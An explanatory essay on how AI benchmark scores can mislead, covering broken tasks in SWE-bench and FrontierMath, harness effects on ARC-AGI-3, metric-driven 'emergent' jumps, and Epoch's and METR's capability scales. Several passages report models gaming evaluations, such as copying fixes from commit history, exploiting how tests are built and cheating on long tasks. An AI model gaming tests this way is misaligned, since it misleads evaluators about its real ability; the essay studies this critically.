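Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *SE* is the standard error of the difference. *S* is 1 when the top models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers called a benchmark highly saturated if *S* was 0.7 or above.

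To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the top scores on a 10,000-question test are 90% and 88%. Treated as a test of 100 questions, it gets an index of 0.82 and counts as highly saturated. With the true number, the index is practically zero. They report that using the full number barely changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the study's five bands. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends on the choice to use the square root. The formula also makes larger tests look less saturated, which explains at least some of the study's finding that they last longer.

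Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The researchers treat this finding cautiously because the groups differed considerably in age, with crowdsourced tests older on average. Two of their examples of lasting benchmarks are also now partly saturated. The ARC-AGI series includes a saturated test, and *BYOB* reports near-perfect scores on many of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

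The result about hidden data comes from comparing only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated and hiding the data cut that to a quarter, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a large benefit from hiding the data.

The index also does not measure leakage. If every company trains on leaked answers, the top scores bunch together and the benchmark looks saturated. If only one company does, its score rises above the rest and the benchmark looks less saturated than it is. Scores also bunch together when several models have mastered the task, whether or not anyone hid the questions. The study gives some reason to doubt that secrecy alone will keep a test useful, but no reason to think that publishing the answers is harmless.

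## Errors in the tasks, the scoring and the test set-up

Keeping questions secret doesn't fix faulty ones. Wrong answer keys lower scores, while overly lenient marking raises them by giving models credit for wrong answers. Whether a fault makes benchmarks overstate AI progress therefore depends on the kind of fault and on whether it affected old and new models equally.

### How SWE-bench marks a bug fix

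SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report a problem by opening an "issue", and a developer then changes the code to resolve it. SWE-bench gives a model the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and the model has to write its own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark marks solutions. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't shown the tests and gets credit only if its code passes all of them. But the project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so code that fixes the same problem in a different way may fail.

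In the original SWE-bench paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but this was on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set that OpenAI published in August 2024. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500. Removing impossible problems raises an unchanged model's score, but by far too little to explain this rise. Even if every discarded problem had been impossible, a score of 1.96% on the 1,699 would have become only about 6.7% on the 500. Later models also had a better harness, which let them explore the project, run code and try again, whereas Claude 2 wrote its fix from files that a search program had picked out.

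### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified found

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

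In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that the issue never mentioned. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer happened to choose, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

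OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. That is 16.4% of the coding benchmark's 500 tasks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably, so it would mostly have found faults that lower scores. The other 362 tasks can't be impossible, since o3 solved them, but some of their tests may be too lenient.

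If the 82 faulty tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. The best models may therefore have been close to solving all the sound tasks, and the test may have caused the slowdown. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned this parameter from a later version of the software.

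Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI hasn't shown that memory explains all of them. But faulty tests make memory help more, because a model that has seen the original fix doesn't need to guess unwritten requirements. Faulty tests lowered scores while memory raised them, and the total score isn't enough to tell which effect was larger.

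OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder pointed out a possible commercial motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' results. But OpenAI published its examples, which outsiders can check, and within five months it also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### An 80% score on a test that is 30% broken

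Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from pairs of consecutive versions of a program in which the later version fixes a bug or adds a feature, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Human experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, which should prevent the kind of guessing that spoiled the earlier test. The best models at first solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks, although they scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

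The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249, or 34.1%.

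OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories, one of which, low-coverage tests, makes tasks easier. These tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models can therefore score above 70%, which would be the maximum if every broken task were impossible.

The other categories are over-strict tests, prompts that leave out requirements, and misleading prompts. These faults make a task unfair but not always impossible. A model may choose the name a test requires because it follows the project's naming conventions, guess a missing requirement correctly, or have memorised details of the original code. OpenAI had found some signs of memorised tasks in SWE-bench Pro too, though they were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

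A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. The last row of the table gives the number of unfair tasks a model would have to pass to reach that score, even if it solved every sound task and passed every low-coverage one.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken, mainly because of low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
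| Passes needed among those broken in other ways | 26 | 36 |

On the engineers' figures, if the model solved every sound task, it would still have to solve a fifth of the unfair ones, which seems plausible. A real model will fail some sound tasks. If it solved 95% of them, it would have to solve a third of the unfair ones.

The model that scored 80.3% could therefore have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks. The low end is the case where it solved all 249 broken tasks and only 338 of the 482 sound ones. The earlier score of 23.3% means about 170 solved tasks, so that model solved at most 35% of the sound ones. Even in the worst case, the best score on sound tasks rose by about 35 points in eight months. The worst case is very unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the tasks nobody flagged are sound. On that assumption, removing the broken tasks could change the size of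 the gain but would not eliminate it.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and software marks the answer right or wrong. The best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

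These two scores come from different sets of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The final figure was 42%. In the top tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private problems and 2 public ones, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Models scored higher across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath but ranked in a similar order, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which describes the errors as small but critical. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4 (18 of 48 private problems), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and 58.5% on the corrected set (24 of 41), according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results.

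So the model's score rose by 21 points without the model changing. If it had solved none of the seven removed problems, removing them would have raised its score to 44%. The other six solved problems must be due to the corrections or to luck, since results vary between runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

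Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the team also gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because the models kept running out. In January 2026 the team found a fault in the software that marks answers, and five model versions gained credit for a problem they had already solved.

The scores of 5% and 97.6% are therefore not from the same test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. A score of about 5% means the older model solved two or three problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have had at most 15 of 41, or 37%, which is still 60 points below GPT-6 Astra. This calculation leaves out the larger token budget, which might have helped the older model too. An exact comparison would require running the older model again on the new set with the new budget.

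Scores within the corrected set are easier to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 58.5%, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% when the corrected set came out in June, and GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%. Each problem is worth 2.4 points. On the original set, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 60%. Scores would have levelled off there, and people could easily have mistaken this for a limit of the models.

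Even with a correct answer key, a problem may not test what its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The rules allow the use of published research, as mathematicians routinely do, but the problem was easier than its place in Tier 4 suggested.

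### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many moves it needs in small games compared with people, and the harness sends the model a new request for each move.

GPT-5.6 Sol, discussed earlier, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

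The researchers changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other to replace old material with a summary (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The researchers estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

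| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to max reasoning added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter, so a measured return to inference compute may hold for only one harness. Oddly, in the set-up that discarded its reasoning, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without reasoning, it perhaps put more of its plans into its notes, which the harness kept, but this is a guess.

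With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points. Changing the harness, at a slightly lower reasoning setting, raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had done so too.

A good harness can even put a weaker model ahead. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the Standard harness, but TNW reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for the same model. Because the developer reported this figure itself, it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

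The harness affects programming scores too. Epoch AI has found that changing it can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 to 15 points, depending on the model. That is about twice as much as the best score rose during the six months that made OpenAI suspect a slowdown. If two companies use different harnesses, a lead of a few points is very weak evidence that one model is better.

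### Is a better harness a real advance?

OpenAI argues that a test that discards a model's earlier reasoning measures it under conditions users don't face, because OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex both preserve it. ARC Prize uses a shared, minimal interface to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It treats a model's performance with its developer's own features as a separate question, and now publishes both scores.

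That seems the right policy, because the two scores suit different purposes. Testers should use the best general-purpose harness available to find out what AI systems can do today, but they have to use the same harness on the old and new models to measure how much the models themselves have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the two settings, although the model had not become more capable. The earlier score had been too low, as it would have been with a faulty answer key.

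A new harness is a real advance if it lets a system do useful work that no system could do before, even if the model's parameters are the same. But it can be hard to tell such an advance from preparation for the test. A harness that keeps the model's reasoning should help with any long task, whereas one with a built-in solver for ARC-style mazes would help with little else. The best check is to freeze the harness and then try it on tasks its builders didn't have in mind.

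GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for its best run with the Standard harness, so higher spending can't explain the higher score. Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, came with a cost per task nearly forty times as high.

Credit is harder to assign when the model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. No engineer supplied these programs, so they are evidence of the model's ability. But the people who set the human baseline had no computer to write programs on, so PRO-LONG scores can't be fairly compared with theirs.

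### Top scores without doing the tasks

In April 2026, researchers reported that agents could earn top scores on leading benchmarks without doing the tasks, by exploiting the way the tests were built and marked. A high score therefore isn't proof of ability if nobody has checked how the model got it, though the finding doesn't show that the models on the leaderboards earned their scores this way.

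However, some models have taken such shortcuts in ordinary testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The company had found that some models copied the fix from the project's commit history, a record of every change to the code, instead of solving the task. The tests can't detect this because a copied fix also passes them.

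More capable models may be better at finding such shortcuts, which would exaggerate progress over time. Over-strict tests have a less predictable effect. They limit the best models' scores most once those models have solved nearly all the other tasks, but they can also favour newer models that have seen the original fixes. Testers can remove the commit history before a test or read a sample of the model's attempts. They also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats, as METR does in its tests of long tasks.

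### Audits and second scores

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked material, and a second score on a cleaner subset if there is one.

Companies could also explain their corrections. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. An employee of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

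Other testers try to leave less room for variation. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes using the same set-up for every model it runs on that benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has no answer key. A model has to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and it has to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model has a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, scored 3%. Lean can't check whether a conjecture has been translated correctly, so people still have to do that.

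The most direct way to measure how much the faults matter would be to report a second score on only the sound tasks. In a large benchmark, this would reduce precision only slightly. SWE-bench Verified would still have 418 tasks without the 82 faulty ones, and the standard error for a model that scores 80% would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points.

The choice of tasks to audit can bias the second score. OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed, so removing the faulty ones would help o3 more than a model that had passed some of them. The audit would also miss any tasks that o3 passed because the tests were too lenient. To avoid this, auditors would have to check a random sample of the tasks that models pass as well as the ones they fail.

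## How the choice of scale changes the apparent speed of progress

Even when a test has sound tasks and fair marking, a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of progress, because its value depends on which tasks the test includes. A model that learns a new technique gains 60 points at once if the technique solves 60 of the test's 100 problems, but only five points if it solves five.

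The marking rule matters as much. Suppose an answer has several parts, and three successive models get each part right with probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95% respectively, independently of the other parts.

| Marking rule | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct part | 80% | 90% | 95% | Slowing down |
| All 10 parts must be right | 11% | 35% | 60% | Nearly a straight line |
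| All 50 parts must be right | 0.001% | 0.5% | 7.7% | Sudden take-off |

Every row shows the same models, and each model makes half as many errors as the one before it, so a chart of error rates on a logarithmic scale would show perfectly steady progress. The first row may be better for judging how much the models have learned, but the second is better for someone who needs ten correct figures on a tax form.

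Progress also appears to slow as scores approach a test's ceiling, even when models are still improving quickly on harder tests. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, but only to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

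Averaging many tests doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the tests and their weights. The company Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in about a week around the release of GPT-6 Astra, adding new tests and dropping the saturated GPQA Diamond. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61 before the revisions and 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second.

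### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

GPT-3's arithmetic barely improved with model size and then jumped, and one possible explanation is the choice of metric. Researchers called such jumps emergent abilities, and some worried that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the metric.

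They start with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly too. If an answer has *L* tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*, as in the table above. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

Researchers tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size.

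Testing on more questions also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, had low but above-chance accuracy. A model that gets 1% of sums right will score zero on a 100-question test about 37% of the time, so a short test can easily make a weak ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that people had identified there appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable choice is correct. That percentage would mean less if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. Rescoring again provides better evidence. The jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

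Other researchers have found jumps that remain under a smoother metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks that still show them. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total gain in score by the median gain from one model size to the next. If scores rise from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 90% as models get larger, the formula gives 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. This is too low to count as a jump, even though the last gain alone is 70 points.

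*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. But some of the improvement at the threshold may be skill at multiple choice, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU scores started rising much earlier when models were trained on practice questions.

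Chance is another possible source of jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that learned addition from different random starting points. The results formed separate clusters of better and worse models, even on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. A company that trains only one model at each size could mistake a lucky run for the effect of size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but these include word length and vocabulary, which are very different from the abilities in dispute.

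The choice of metric therefore explains many of the published jumps, though probably not all. The jumps can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, so a model's usefulness can jump while its underlying skill grows smoothly. A smooth metric helps with forecasting only if researchers choose it before the jump and know what score makes a model useful.

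### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to follow progress for longer than any one test lasts. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

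The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If capability rose steadily, progress would look like a rapid breakthrough on the ARC-AGI chart and a slow climb on the WeirdML chart.

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. This allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is about 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 below the hard one's. The new model is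 therefore about 40 points above the old one.

Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute. Ho and colleagues still found that estimated capability rises in a roughly straight line over time. The comparison across years assumes that one number is enough to describe each model. If the linking model in the example had been trained specifically for the easy test, the two tests would appear further apart in difficulty than they are, and the old and new models would appear further apart in capability.

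### What an ECI point means

Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores determine the rest of the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, this means that a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. But 10-point gains may differ in how much effort they take and how useful they are.

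*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the intervals on a capability scale comes from the modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Educational testing has also run into this problem. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* describes an older method of placing school grades on a common scale, which is self-consistent but uses different units from the modern method.

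The objection is right. Anyone could replace *C* with 2^(*C*/5), rewrite the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The same trend would be a straight line on the old scale and an exponential curve on the new one. This replacement is plausible because Epoch AI noticed when it launched the index that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling about every 130 days.

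A change in the pace of progress on a fixed scale is more informative than the shape of the line, but stretching part of the scale could also create or hide such a change.

### Did the index speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so values can differ by a few tenths between editions. These come from several.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
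| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of four measures, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In a later analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to two groups of record-setting models. The line for reasoning models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year, while the line for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6.

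The slower rate depends heavily on its starting point. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that it held the record for about a year, longer than any model since, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the record for models without reasoning rose by 11 points. The margins of error are several points wide, so a rate based on two models is rough. Still, the rise suggests that much of the speed-up happened without reasoning models, the first of which came five months after Epoch AI's original break in April 2024.

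GPT-4's position is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. A true value near the lower end would mean that progress before 2024 was faster than the central estimates suggest, while one near the upper end would mean a greater contrast between the periods.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks aren't independent of the models they measure, because people write them with current models in mind. The acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizon could therefore come from a shared measurement flaw. One plausible cause is that developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers, and both measures consist largely of such tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that this inflates some models' positions.

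Since then the line has predicted the record well. It gave 165.3 for early September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The line reaches 168 in mid-November.

### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit. It pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent on each task about six times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which can be written as

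chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This is the ECI's formula with ln *H* as the capability and ln *t* as the difficulty. The important difference is that METR gets the difficulty of a task from people's working times, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores of the models.

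METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model's odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length, its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, where they are even. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects a model's apparent ability more than the apparent speed of progress.

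The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also doesn't separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

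### Seven months or three

The speed of progress on this scale depends on where the trend starts and which tasks are in the set. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set with more long tasks.

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original set | About 7 months (roughly 200 days) | 3-fold |
| Since 2023, original set | 165 days | 5-fold |
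| Since 2023, revised set | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, revised set | 89 days | 17-fold |

The second and third rows cover the same period. METR (2026) reports that the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, although no model had changed. The figure of 89 days predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

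An hour of human work isn't a constant unit of difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve relating difficulty to task length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

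The easy stretch affects the recent trend but can't explain all of the speed-up. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and most of that tenfold rise lay in the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so after o1 the horizon doubled about every 100 days, entirely on the harder stretch.

### Running out of long tasks

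The 12-hour figure is the weak point in that calculation. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time since o1 anywhere between about 60 and 140 days. Even doubling every 140 days is faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025, but the range is too wide to show whether progress sped up or slowed down within the last year or so.

The interval is wide because a horizon estimate needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, the remaining tasks can't put a firm upper limit on its ability. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the best scores bunch together near 100%, whereas this one gives high and very uncertain estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours for the same model to 8 or 20. In May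 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

How testers score runs in which a model cheats is another choice of scale. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they leave those runs out, and 70% if they count them as successes. In June 2026 METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different treatment of cheating, and didn't regard them as robust.

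METR has since extended its tests. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement. A single horizon for both kinds of task would depend on how many of each the set contained.

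### Time, methods and money

Neither scale shows diminishing returns over time. The ECI record rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. METR wrote that it had seen no sign that growth in time horizons was slowing, although its recent measurements are too uncertain to reveal a moderate slowdown.

Gains on these scales don't measure returns to compute, because companies kept increasing the amount they used. Neither the ECI formula nor METR's curve has a term for compute or cost, so a laboratory that gained 14 points a year by quadrupling its compute would look the same as one that gained them through better methods on a fixed budget.

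The same gap allows competing forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. There is less reason to expect this slowdown if better methods caused the speed-up, and the trend so far is consistent with either explanation.

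Researchers need data from inside a company to tell these explanations apart. METR spent from August to October 2026 at Anthropic with access to staff, records of training and compute, and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on a benchmark index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

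*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, notes that with public scores from only the released models, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Data from the unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called this figure very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't test the explanation because Anthropic removed, before the report came out, most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

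## Whether higher scores carry over to real work

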